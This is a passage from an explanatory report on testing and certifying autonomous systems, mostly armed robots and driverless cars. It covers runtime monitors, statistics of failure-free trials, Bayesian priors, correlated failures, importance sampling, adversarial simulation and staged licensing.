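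The approach is especially useful against risks that nobody has identified, because the truck's monitor blocks the outcome whichever flaw in the driving software would have caused it. The Department of Defense also points out that testers can try bolder experiments when a monitor is there to intervene.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of an unmanned aircraft that has to stay within a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can tell where the aircraft is, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, so the guard needs no AI. They call such a system "assuredly guarded". A self-driving car is usually harder to guard, because the guard needs to know where the other road users are and typically relies on machine learning to find them. Sometimes the buyer can change the task instead. A driverless shuttle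 bus on its own closed track has little need for sophisticated perception. (Restricting where a machine may operate is also a way to grant permission in stages.)

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, applied similar reasoning to traffic in 2017. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, gives a minimum following distance:

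$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and the front car never brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. The first three terms repeat the truck's rule. The last term is the distance the front car travels while stopping, so the boundary now moves.

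Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the minimum is

$$10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ metres.}$$

If the gap falls below this, the rear car has to brake. As long as the assumptions hold, it will not hit the car in front, however hard that car brakes within its limit. Other rules cover sideways distances, right of way and places where a pedestrian may be hidden from view. The model is meant to ensure that a car never causes a collision, but another driver can still run into it from behind.

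Developers have to choose the numbers themselves, because proof can't determine them. If a developer assumes the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the minimum gap rises to 45.4 metres. Assuming the worst about everything will produce a car that leaves very large gaps, which other drivers will fill.

### Where the guarantees stop

A proof applies to a model of the machine, and the real machine may not match that model. If rain halves the truck's braking to 2 m/s², stopping from 11 m/s takes about 30 metres instead of 15. The truck then leaves its permitted area, even though the proof is still correct. The engineer can add wet roads to the model, but she then has to know how slippery they get.

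Faulty perception is worse, because the monitor may rely on the same faulty data. Suppose a car's sensors report a gap of 41 metres when the true gap is 35. The reported gap is large enough that the monitor does not act. If the car in front then brakes at its limit, the rear car hits it at about 24 km/h, even though the rear car responds exactly as the model requires. If the sensors miss the car in front altogether, the monitor has no distance to check.

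A separate, simpler sensor with automatic emergency braking would help, but Bloomfield and Rushby do not think it provides full assurance. Cars crash in many ways other than hitting something ahead, and one American study sorted human drivers' crashes into 37 categories. An emergency brake that triggers too easily would also keep interrupting safe driving.

The property to be proved is harder to state for a weapon than for the truck. "Outside the area" is an inequality between coordinates, but to prove that a robot never fires at a civilian, an engineer would need a similar definition of "civilian" in terms of what the robot's sensors measure, and nobody has one. Even people cannot settle the question by appearance alone, because under the law of war civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, so someone's protected status can change while their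 clothes stay the same.

The engineer could instead prove a related property, for example that the robot fires only when its software gives a target a "fighter" score above 0.99. That proof would cover only the score, which may be wrong. Proving local robustness does not help much either. If the network mistakes a farmer for a fighter in one picture, the proof would guarantee the same mistake in every nearly identical picture.

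The developers of an armed robot could still prove that it never leaves its patrol area, never fires while its measured position is outside the permitted zone, and never fires after receiving an order to stop. The remaining risk of these hazards comes mostly from failures of brakes, radios and positioning equipment, which engineers already know how to estimate. But the safety of a farmer inside the permitted zone depends on the vision software, and for that the developers have to argue from trials that mistakes are rare enough.

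## How much confidence do failure-free trials give?

Suppose the armed robot goes on $n$ test patrols inside its permitted zone and never fires at anyone it shouldn't. If its failure rate is $p$ and the patrols are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds for the next, the chance of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The higher the failure rate, the less likely the clean record. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

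$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

After 59 clean patrols, the upper limit on the failure rate is just under 5%. So two months of daily patrols without a mistake would only just rule out a robot that wrongly attacks someone on one patrol in 20. To rule out one in 10,000, the testers need 29,956 clean patrols, which would take about eight years at ten a day.

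### What a single failure costs

If the robot makes one mistake, the testers can carry on, but they need a longer record. The limit is now the rate at which one failure or none has a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

For one in 10,000, this gives about 47,400 patrols, and a second failure would raise it to about 63,000.

The testers should decide before they start how many failures they will allow. Suppose they plan to stop at 29,956 patrols if there have been no failures, and to continue to 47,400 if there has been one. A robot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.6% chance of passing at the second, so the plan gives about 92% confidence instead of 95%.

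A robot that meets the safety limit can still fail the test. One that wrongly attacks someone on 1 in 20,000 patrols is twice as safe as it needs to be, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 patrols without a mistake. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants a good chance of passing on the first attempt therefore has to build a robot much safer than the limit requires.

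### Hundreds of millions of miles

The problem is greater for driverless cars because fatal crashes are so rare per mile. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the zero-failure formula to calculate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's whole test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, though commercial fleets have since driven far more.

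Testing for more common events takes much less driving. Reported injuries require 3.9 million miles, or two months for the same hundred cars, and reported crashes require 1.6 million. Accepting 50% confidence, as carmakers sometimes do for components, would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million, while requiring 99% would raise the total to about 420 million.

All these figures assume a perfect record, but a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore ask how far a fleet would have to drive if some people did die. If its true death rate were 20% below the human one, it would need about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing that it was safer. For an 80% chance it would need 11 billion miles, which would take a hundred cars about 500 years. If the fleet were only 5% safer, it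 would need 215 billion miles. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would have to drive the same total distance.

### The aircraft engineers' argument

Engineers who certify aircraft software had reached this conclusion more than 20 years earlier. They often want the chance of a catastrophic failure to be around one in a billion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software with that chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, which would take 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running together. To support the rate with 95% confidence, a test would have to run three times as long without a failure.

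Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also looked at two possible solutions. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate to the final version. They tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and it would take about 340,000 years of testing to find the last one alone. Across the experiment's six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

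The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the software, so that if one fails, another can take over. If two versions each fail on one patrol in 10,000, and do so independently, both will fail together on only one in 100 million. But if 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, both will fail together on about one patrol in a million, which is a hundred times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at such low rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to assume it.

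Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made a similar case in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They wrote that the reliability that society demands of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. Their best-known result, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, is that after $n$ hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another $n$ hours without one is only about 50%. One way to get this number is to treat every failure rate as equally likely at the start. The chance that $n$ more trials will be clean is then

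$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

The army with 200 robots would run 30,000 missions in its first six months. If the robots had completed 30,000 test patrols without a wrongful attack, the army would have roughly a 50% chance of getting through those six months without one.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the result to airliners, which must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testing alone would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies tested in parallel. Yet airliners are certified, and their safety record suggests they deserve to be. Certifiers also examine how engineers designed and built the software, so they are not relying on testing "in the absence of other information".

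### Starting with some justified confidence

Bayesian inference combines that other information with the trials. Before the trials, the assessor expresses her beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, which she then updates with the test results. But when there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which she usually cannot justify.

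Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini and others at City, University of London developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended it to driverless cars. The assessor only has to justify one main statement, that the failure rate is no higher than a target $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim she wants to make, that the rate is no higher than $p$.

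When there have been no failures, this worst-case prior has just two points. It puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$, the highest that still meets the target, and the remaining $1-\theta$ on a rate barely above $p$, the lowest that still breaks the claim. The clean record then does as little as possible to separate a good machine from a bad one. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence $C$ after $n$ clean trials is at least

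$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

and so the number of clean trials needed is

$$n = \frac{\ln\dfrac{(1-\theta)\,C}{\theta\,(1-C)}}{\ln\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}}$$

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the robot's failure rate is effectively nil, and she wants 95% confidence that it is below one in 10,000. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the top line is $\ln 2.11 = 0.747$, the bottom line is very nearly 0.0001, and the answer is 7,472 clean patrols. That is a quarter of what the zero-failure formula requires. The saving depends almost entirely on the prior:

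| Prior confidence that the rate is effectively nil | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in one in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,400 |
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 80% | 15,600 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row looks absurd but is correct. Someone who is already 95% confident needs no trials to become 95% confident. The first row shows that a pessimist needs more trials than the ordinary formula requires. (The comparison is not quite like for like, because Bayesian confidence is the probability that the claim is true, given the prior, and ordinary confidence is not.)

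Zhao and colleagues assume 90% prior confidence that driverless cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. The cars must then drive 69 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million, to show that they are at least as safe as humans. With 10% prior confidence, they must drive 476 million.

If the assessor can justify a prior only for a target of one in 5,000, no number of failure-free trials will support a claim of one in 10,000, because her prior doesn't rule out a rate between the two. The worst-case prior depends on the claim. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an assessor who uses the worst-case prior for one measure to assess another will make errors that are always optimistic.

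### How a failure affects the prior

A strong prior makes clean trials more valuable but a failure much more damaging. If the assessor was 90% confident that the failure rate was exactly zero, one wrongful attack disproves that belief, and the method leaves her with no confidence in the claim, no matter how many clean patrols follow.

She can avoid this by also stating the lowest failure rate she considers possible. Say she is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and certain that it is at least 1 in 10 million. She then needs about 8,300 patrols without a failure, but if there is one failure she needs about 76,600, far more than the 47,400 that someone with no prior would need. The number rises so much because, in the worst case, a good robot would hardly ever fail, so a failure is strong evidence that she has a bad one.

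*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a driverless car's monitor, which can fail either by intervening for no reason or by missing a real danger. If the assessor's prior covers only the total failure rate, she cannot rule out that good monitors fail in only one of these ways. A single failure of the other kind then reduces her confidence to zero, and no finite number of failure-free trials will bring it back to 95%.

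If an assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure, as she may be able to, confidence can recover after an error, but slowly. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error, and it needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions for confidence to recover. If the log had recorded that a failure occurred but not which kind, the same method would have given a figure about a thousand times smaller. That figure would be too optimistic, even though the method is designed to be cautious. A weapons program that uses its test records this way should therefore record what went wrong each time as well as how often failures occur.

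### What could justify the prior to a sceptic?

The 90% has to come from evidence other than the trials, or the program will count the same evidence twice. For conventional software, assessors rely on rigorous development and a close examination of the design. Software with no faults never fails, so confidence that there are no faults is confidence in a failure rate of zero. Bloomfield and Rushby say that someone who is 95% confident that the software has no faults, and then sees $n$ hours without failure, can expect about $10n$ more.

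Zhao and colleagues do not think engineers can reach that kind of confidence in a learned component, because nobody understands its inner workings well enough. They suggest getting the prior from a simple safety monitor that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. Such a monitor could justify a strong prior that the robot will stay in its permitted zone, but not that it won't shoot the farmer there. They consider the problem of supporting strong enough priors for driverless cars unsolved.

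Experts can also estimate the prior. Salako and Muhammad point to formal procedures for collecting expert judgement, which American nuclear risk assessments have used. These procedures reduce some biases and make the reasoning easier to check, but they do not uncover a true prior that exists independently of the experts.

A sceptic has good reason to want more than this. In a talk to a workshop of dependability researchers, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) said that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are improbable enough to permit operation are "so often wrong". The most convincing reply would be a track record. If assessors had been 90% confident in each of a hundred earlier systems, and about 90 of those had met their targets in service, there would be some reason to trust their next 90%. For autonomous weapons, there are few earlier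 systems to count. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, written with John Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed experiments to test a theory that predicts failure-free operation from the confidence that software standards provide.

In the meantime, a program can show its reviewers the whole calculation and let them enter their own prior. A reviewer who would accept a prior of 80% instead of 90% can see from the table that she should ask for about twice as many trials. At 50%, the prior barely reduces the number of trials needed.

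### When the trials do not match the formula

Every number so far depends on four assumptions: the trials are independent, they resemble real use, the software stays the same and nobody is trying to make it fail. In practice, any of them can be wrong.

**Independence.** If the robot does its 30,000 patrols during one dry summer, 30,000 successes may reflect one long stretch of easy conditions. Salako and Muhammad model this by letting the chance of failure on each trial depend on the result of the previous one. If the assessor has any doubt that the trials are independent, her worst-case confidence rises at first as clean results accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because lasting good conditions become a better explanation for a very long clean run than a safe machine. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, likewise find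 that failure-free results can undermine confidence unless other evidence rules out such explanations. The practical remedy is to spread trials over seasons, sites and crews, and to find out what the clean ones had in common.

**Conditions that match use.** If a fraction $f$ of real missions takes place in conditions that the testers never tried, the robot could fail on every one of them and still have a perfect test record. The limit on its overall failure rate is then roughly

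$$\frac{3}{n}(1-f) + f$$

If one real mission in 1,000 takes place in untested conditions, the limit after 30,000 clean patrols rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. More trials of the same kind would barely change this. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testers need a reliable way to tell whether each trial succeeded. If observers notice only half of the robot's wrongful decisions, a clean record of 30,000 patrols supports a limit of only 1 in 5,000.

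The formula applies to one version of the software. Salako and Muhammad say that their results hold only between significant updates or changes of environment. After a failure, developers will naturally want to fix the cause and ignore the failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) describes a more cautious approach, in which they count the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing. Even this is optimistic if the fix introduced a new fault.

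Trends in past failures don't prove that the latest version is safe either. Zhao and colleagues fitted eight growth models to 528 occasions over 51 months on which a human driver had to take over from one of Waymo's cars. After some correction, most of the models gave similar estimates of the typical distance to the next takeover, about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. These estimates are useful for planning tests, but if the latest update had made the cars much more dangerous, the models would not reflect this until the next failure. Developers therefore need some way to decide how much retesting each update requires.

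**No adapting enemy.** Suppose the robot has a flaw that ordinary missions would trigger once in 100,000, like the one with the people under a plastic sheet. 30,000 test patrols would have a 74% chance of never triggering it. A flaw that rare may be tolerable in peacetime. But an enemy who discovers it and wants the army to kill civilians could set up the same scene every day. The failure rate would then depend on how often the enemy chose to do this, which the tests don't measure. Testers have to look for such flaws deliberately, as an enemy would.

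### When every copy fails together

A program can finish its trials sooner by testing many robots at once. With 200 robots each doing one patrol a day, 30,000 patrols would take 150 days. If the results are independent, these patrols give as much confidence as 30,000 patrols by one robot.

But the robots run the same software, so they are open to the shared failures that Sparrow and colleagues warn of. In the extreme case, whatever makes one robot fail on a given day, such as a certain kind of haze, makes all 200 fail. The program has then run 150 independent trials instead of 30,000. After 150 clean days, the 95% limit on the chance that the whole fleet fails on a given day is about 1 in 50. Real fleets will be somewhere between this case and full independence, and testers can't tell where from a clean record, because they have seen no failures and so can't see whether failures happen together.

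Shared failures also change the danger that a given failure rate poses to people near the robots. Suppose each of the 200 robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly attacking someone on any given day. If the robots fail independently, the army can expect about seven wrongful attacks a year, nearly always one at a time. If they all fail together, it can expect 200 in a single day about once every 27 years. The average number of attacks is the same in both cases, and the program would report the same failure rate for each robot. If the failures were independent, commanders could investigate the first attack and withdraw the other robots before many more people died, but they might not have that chance if all the robots failed at once.

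An army that plans for one robot to cover for another faces the same problem. Two soldiers who look at the same figure through dust may disagree, which can make them hold fire. Two identical robots with similar views of the farmer will probably both mistake his tool for a rifle, so their agreement adds little evidence that they are right. A reviewer should therefore ask for limits on both the failure rate of each robot and the number that could fail at once.

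## Can simulation and deliberate searches for failure replace missing trials?

Tate and Sparrow propose calling a system dependable to the extent that people have tried as hard as possible to prove it undependable and failed. This resembles Karl Popper's view that scientists should test a theory by trying to refute it. Tate and Sparrow say that current practice is instead to do the least testing that can support a pass.

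A tester who only needs 29,956 clean patrols has an incentive to run them in good weather on an empty field, whereas one trying to refute the claim that the robot is safe will start with haze, dusk and farmers carrying long tools. Each clean patrol in those harder conditions should do more to convince a sceptic. The drawback for a program office, as Tate and Sparrow accept, is that test plans built around searching for failures are unpredictable in both duration and scope.

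The testers chose the conditions because they were difficult, so the search also doesn't produce a failure rate. To get a rate, they have to know how often each condition arises in use.

### Testing rare conditions more often than they occur

Suppose that in one encounter out of 10,000, the robot meets someone carrying a long tool at dusk. Testers stage this 100 times, and the robot holds fire every time. By the zero-failure formula, its failure rate in this condition is below about 3%. The condition therefore adds at most

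$$0.03 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.000003$$

to the overall failure rate, or 3 in a million. If the testers had waited for such people to turn up, they would have needed about a million encounters to see 100 of them.

This is a simple case of importance sampling, in which testers try dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then reweight the results. If a situation $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in real use and $q(x)$ in the tests, a failure in that situation gets the weight

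$$W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of trials. Say a simulator produces the person with the tool in half of 1,000 encounters, and the robot wrongly fires at 10 of them. Each failure has a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is 2 in a million. Without the weights, it would be 1 in 100.

The calculation depends on the figure of one in 10,000. If such people turn up once in 1,000 encounters, the limit is 10 times higher. The staged encounters also have to resemble the real ones, and 100 encounters with the same actor holding the same rake would not. The limit of 3 in a million covers only this condition, so the testers need separate limits for all the others. Any situation that could cause a failure must have some chance of appearing in the tests. If the simulator never produces people huddled under a plastic sheet, weighting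 the results cannot correct for their absence.

An enemy can make a dangerous condition more common by staging it, so weapons testers should report the limit for each condition as well as the weighted total.

### Simulated drivers that learn to cause crashes

Importance sampling is hard to apply to traffic because a crash may depend on what several drivers do over many seconds. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create dangerous moments. These drivers usually behave like the human drivers in recorded traffic. When a crash is possible, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle does something dangerous, such as cutting in. Each crash gets a weight that corrects for how unlikely the manoeuvre would have been in ordinary traffic.

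The car under test crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 tests against these drivers, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed within the precision of the experiment. Using these drivers greatly reduced the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%, as the table shows.

| Setting | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained drivers |
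|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

Feng and colleagues call their method "unbiased" because it gives the same answer on average as ordinary simulated traffic would. If real drivers make mistakes that the simulated ones never make, the method only reaches the wrong answer faster. The researchers varied the other vehicles and the road layout, but not the weather. One version of the training also led the method to underestimate the crash rate. The researchers could see this because they had run some 234 million ordinary tests for comparison, which most users of the method would hope to avoid doing.

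The Michigan group has since built a public simulator, which Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe in *TeraSim*. Its users can insert hazards such as jaywalkers and roadworks. Each moving hazard has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a much slower car has a small probability of running into it. The developers adjust these probabilities to match real crash records.

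In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turn this work into a test that outsiders can run without seeing a car's software. One half resembles a driving test, with set situations at several levels of difficulty. The other half uses importance sampling to estimate the crash rate over whole trips. In *Part II* (2026), they report the results of trying the test on Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulated city traffic by day and in good weather.

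Autoware passed 6 of the 14 parts of the driving test. It collided in 79% of cases where someone crossed the road away from a crosswalk. Its estimated crash rate was 3 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times that of human drivers. The test also revealed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

The passes are less convincing than the failures. Autoware had no collisions in 36 cases, each run three times, and so passed the part about vehicles cutting in. Liu and colleagues chose the cases to give 95% confidence, assuming that a car that avoids a crash in one case will very probably avoid one in similar cases. Tate and Sparrow doubt that this holds for autonomous systems. Without that assumption, 36 randomly drawn cases without a collision would only show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below about 8%.

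### Finding the likeliest failure

Engineers who want to fix a machine need to see how it fails, and they will usually want to start with the failures most likely to happen. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes a way to find them. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, a learning program controls the machine's surroundings in a simulator. At each step it chooses an event, such as a pedestrian speeding up or a sensor giving a noisy reading. The machine responds, and the simulator reports how likely the event was and whether the machine has failed. The learning program's score rises if the machine fails and falls with each unlikely event. In effect, it looks for the run that maximises

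$$\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid s_t)$$

among all the runs that end in failure, where $p(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of event $a_t$ in state $s_t$. A crash that takes two independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 100, scores better than one that takes a single event with a probability of 1 in a million.

Lee used the method to find the most likely near-collisions between aircraft using a prototype collision-avoidance system. Another version searches for cases where one system fails and another does not, which would help compare software before and after an update. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to driverless cars and found that deep learning uncovered more likely failures than those found by an older search technique, with less computing.

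The most likely failure is not always the most useful one to know about. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the search tends to produce crashes that no car could have avoided and to find the same kinds of failure repeatedly. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge about driving into the score. The probability of a single failing run also does not give the overall failure rate. A flaw that 1,000 different runs can trigger, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, is 100 times as likely to cause a failure as a flaw that only one run can trigger, with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

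### Finding where behaviour changes

The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, developed by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, helps testers decide which live tests are worth running. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) explains that the tool looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in the mission causes a large change in the result. In one simulated mission, changing an obstacle's coordinate from 0.80 to 0.79 made the difference between a collision and a safe but incomplete mission.

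The tool runs some missions in simulation, fits a rough model to the results, and picks new missions where the model predicts results will vary most and where few have been run. At the end, it gives testers pairs of nearly identical missions that turned out differently. This partly answers Tate and Sparrow's complaint that nobody knows in advance where an autonomous system's performance changes sharply. But one of the main experiments varied only five numbers, far fewer than the conditions an armed robot would meet.

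Random errors also blur the boundaries. When Mullins and colleagues let the vehicle's navigation drift by a metre per second, the tool classified the whole test space as a boundary. They restored clear boundaries by replacing pass or fail with measurements, such as the distance to a waypoint. In one pair of missions found using pass or fail, the vehicle made the same decisions both times but touched a forbidden area in one. In a pair found using distances, it decided to head home at different points.

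The Department of Defense recommends the tool, along with a similar one called BEAST Mode (Boundary Exploration through Adaptive Sampling Techniques). Both depend on a simulation that represents the real system well enough.

### Mixing real machines with simulated ones

Military testers also combine simulation with real equipment in an approach called live, virtual and constructive testing. Live tests use real people and machines in a real place. In virtual tests, real people operate simulated machines. In constructive tests, the people are simulated too. The Department of Defense advises programs to begin with mostly constructive tests and add virtual and live ones as the system matures.

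The armed robot could patrol a real field while a simulator feeds it data about a farmer approaching with a long tool. Testers could repeat this hundreds of times without putting anyone in danger, and the robot's motors, brakes and computer would all be real. But if they feed the farmer's position straight into the robot's model of its surroundings, the test covers only the robot's decisions, not whether its camera can tell a tool from a rifle. To test the camera, they would need realistic simulated images or a dummy in the field.

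The Air Force has a system called TACE for tests of this kind, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. TACE, also from the Johns Hopkins laboratory, sits between an aircraft's autonomous software and its autopilot. It monitors the software's commands, sends back data such as position and speed, and acts as a run-time monitor.

### What would make an outsider believe a simulation?

A simulation needs far less credibility to reveal a flaw than to rule one out. If the robot fires at people under plastic sheets in a crude simulation, testers can check with dummies and a real sheet, and they lose an afternoon if it was a false alarm. Tate and Sparrow therefore want simulations that explore a system's decisions, and care less about reproducing the physical world in detail. But if testers want to use simulated patrols without failures as evidence that the robot is safe, the simulation has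 to be accurate for every patrol that matters.

Comparing simulated outcomes with live trials gives little reassurance. Suppose the robot completes 10 million simulated patrols without a wrongful attack. If the simulation were perfect, the limit on the robot's failure rate would be 3 in 10 million. Testers then repeat 300 randomly chosen patrols live, and the outcomes all match. The simulation could still be wrong about up to 1% of patrols, and any of those patrols could involve a wrongful attack in reality. The limit on the real failure rate is therefore about 1%, which is what 300 clean live patrols would have shown without a simulation.

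Testers learn more from measuring stopping distances than from counting collisions. Suppose a car stops on average 2 metres short of a pedestrian, both in simulation and in reality, and that the distances follow a bell curve. The standard deviation is 0.5 metres in simulation but 1 metre in reality. The simulated car would then hit the pedestrian about once in 32,000 tries and the real one about once in 44. A few dozen live braking tests would probably reveal the difference in spread, even if none ended in a collision. The Department of Defense rightly tells testers to compare variability as well as averages. The developer should also state in advance how large an error the simulation may have, and show how an error of that size would change the estimated failure rate.

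The simulation's developers should not have used the live trials to build or tune it. The simulator in the Michigan study produced 2.93 crashes per million miles for human drivers, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Liu and colleagues had repeatedly adjusted the simulator's rates of human error to make its crashes resemble real ones, so the close match mostly shows that the adjustment worked. Predicting crashes in a city not used in the tuning would be a harder test. A regulator would still want to know whether the driverless car's simulated crashes match its real ones, which a match for human drivers does not show.

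Someone other than the developer should choose the scenarios, since a developer who knows them in advance can tune the machine to pass. The Department of Defense recommends that the government own the simulation and keep it separate from the developer's goals. It also wants testers to run the machine's actual software where practical, though the contract may not give them access. Software designed to decide in real time may also behave unrealistically when a simulator speeds it up, which removes much of the advantage of simulation. Even with these precautions, the department warns that simulation should complement live testing, not replace it.

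### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no flaws may mean that the machine is good or that the search was bad. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues used an ordinary learning method to train the surrounding traffic to cause crashes, but the traffic never learned to raise the car's crash rate. It did learn to when they trained it against the same car using only the moments when a crash was near, discarding 99.3% of the steps. A team with only the ordinary method could have honestly reported that it had tried hard to make the car crash and failed.

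So the value of an unsuccessful search depends on its power, meaning the probability that it would have found a serious flaw if there was one. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot has such a flaw. If the search has a power of 90% and finds nothing, she should lower this to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%.$$

If the power is only 10%, she should still think the chance is 47%. Tate and Sparrow's standard of trying as hard as possible does not distinguish between these two cases, because a team can try that hard with a poor method.

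Testers can measure power by planting known faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the searchers find, a technique called fault seeding. The searchers must not know what or where the faults are. If they find 18 of 20 planted faults, their power is about 90% for faults of that kind. If they also find nine real faults, there were probably about 10, so one is likely to remain. But 20 faults is such a small sample that even finding all of them would only show, with 95% confidence, that the searchers can find at least 86% of similar faults.

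Mullins and colleagues made artificial test problems in which they knew where the boundaries were, and measured how much of each boundary their search found. The search did better than spreading the tests evenly, but its advantage shrank as they added noise, and eventually disappeared. A team that measures its search's power in a clean simulation therefore can't assume the same power in a noisy one, let alone in the field.

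The larger difficulty is that engineers can plant only faults they can think of. To get more realistic ones, testers can put back faults that earlier versions of the system had, particularly those that were found only by accident, and see whether the current search finds them. They can also borrow faults from similar machines. An outside reviewer could choose some of the faults and keep the list secret until the search is over, so that she doesn't have to take the program office's word for how thoroughly it searched.

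## How can evidence build up over development and use?

By the time a program reaches its final test, it may have years of records showing what went wrong, how testers found it and what developers changed. Traditional testing makes little use of those records. A military aircraft that passes its operational tests goes into service, and one that fails goes back to developmental testing, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

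Tate and colleagues propose evidence-based licensure instead, modelled on the driving licence. An authority permits a system to carry out particular missions in particular conditions, and widens the permission as evidence accumulates. Similarly, a driving applicant's age, training, road test and record give the authority enough assurance to let her drive a car, but not a bus, even though this evidence doesn't prove that she will never crash.

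Tate and colleagues say that, besides test results, the authority can use proofs about the design, comparisons between what the machine did and what it should have done, earlier permissions for related tasks, and the machine's record in similar conditions. In their example, strong winds push a reconnaissance drone off course, which is most dangerous near trees and buildings. The authority might first let it fly in light winds over flat ground, then in strong winds or among obstacles but not both, and only later without these restrictions.

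### What the history adds to a final test

Tate and Sparrow suggest that sufficient evidence may have to include a system's entire test history, because a final pass or fail cannot give the same assurance. For example, suppose two patrol vehicles each complete a final test of 3,000 trips without a dangerous mistake. During development, vehicle A's testers found 40 kinds of dangerous mistake, but no new kinds in the last 20,000 trips. Vehicle B's testers were still finding a new kind about every 2,000 trips when the final test began.

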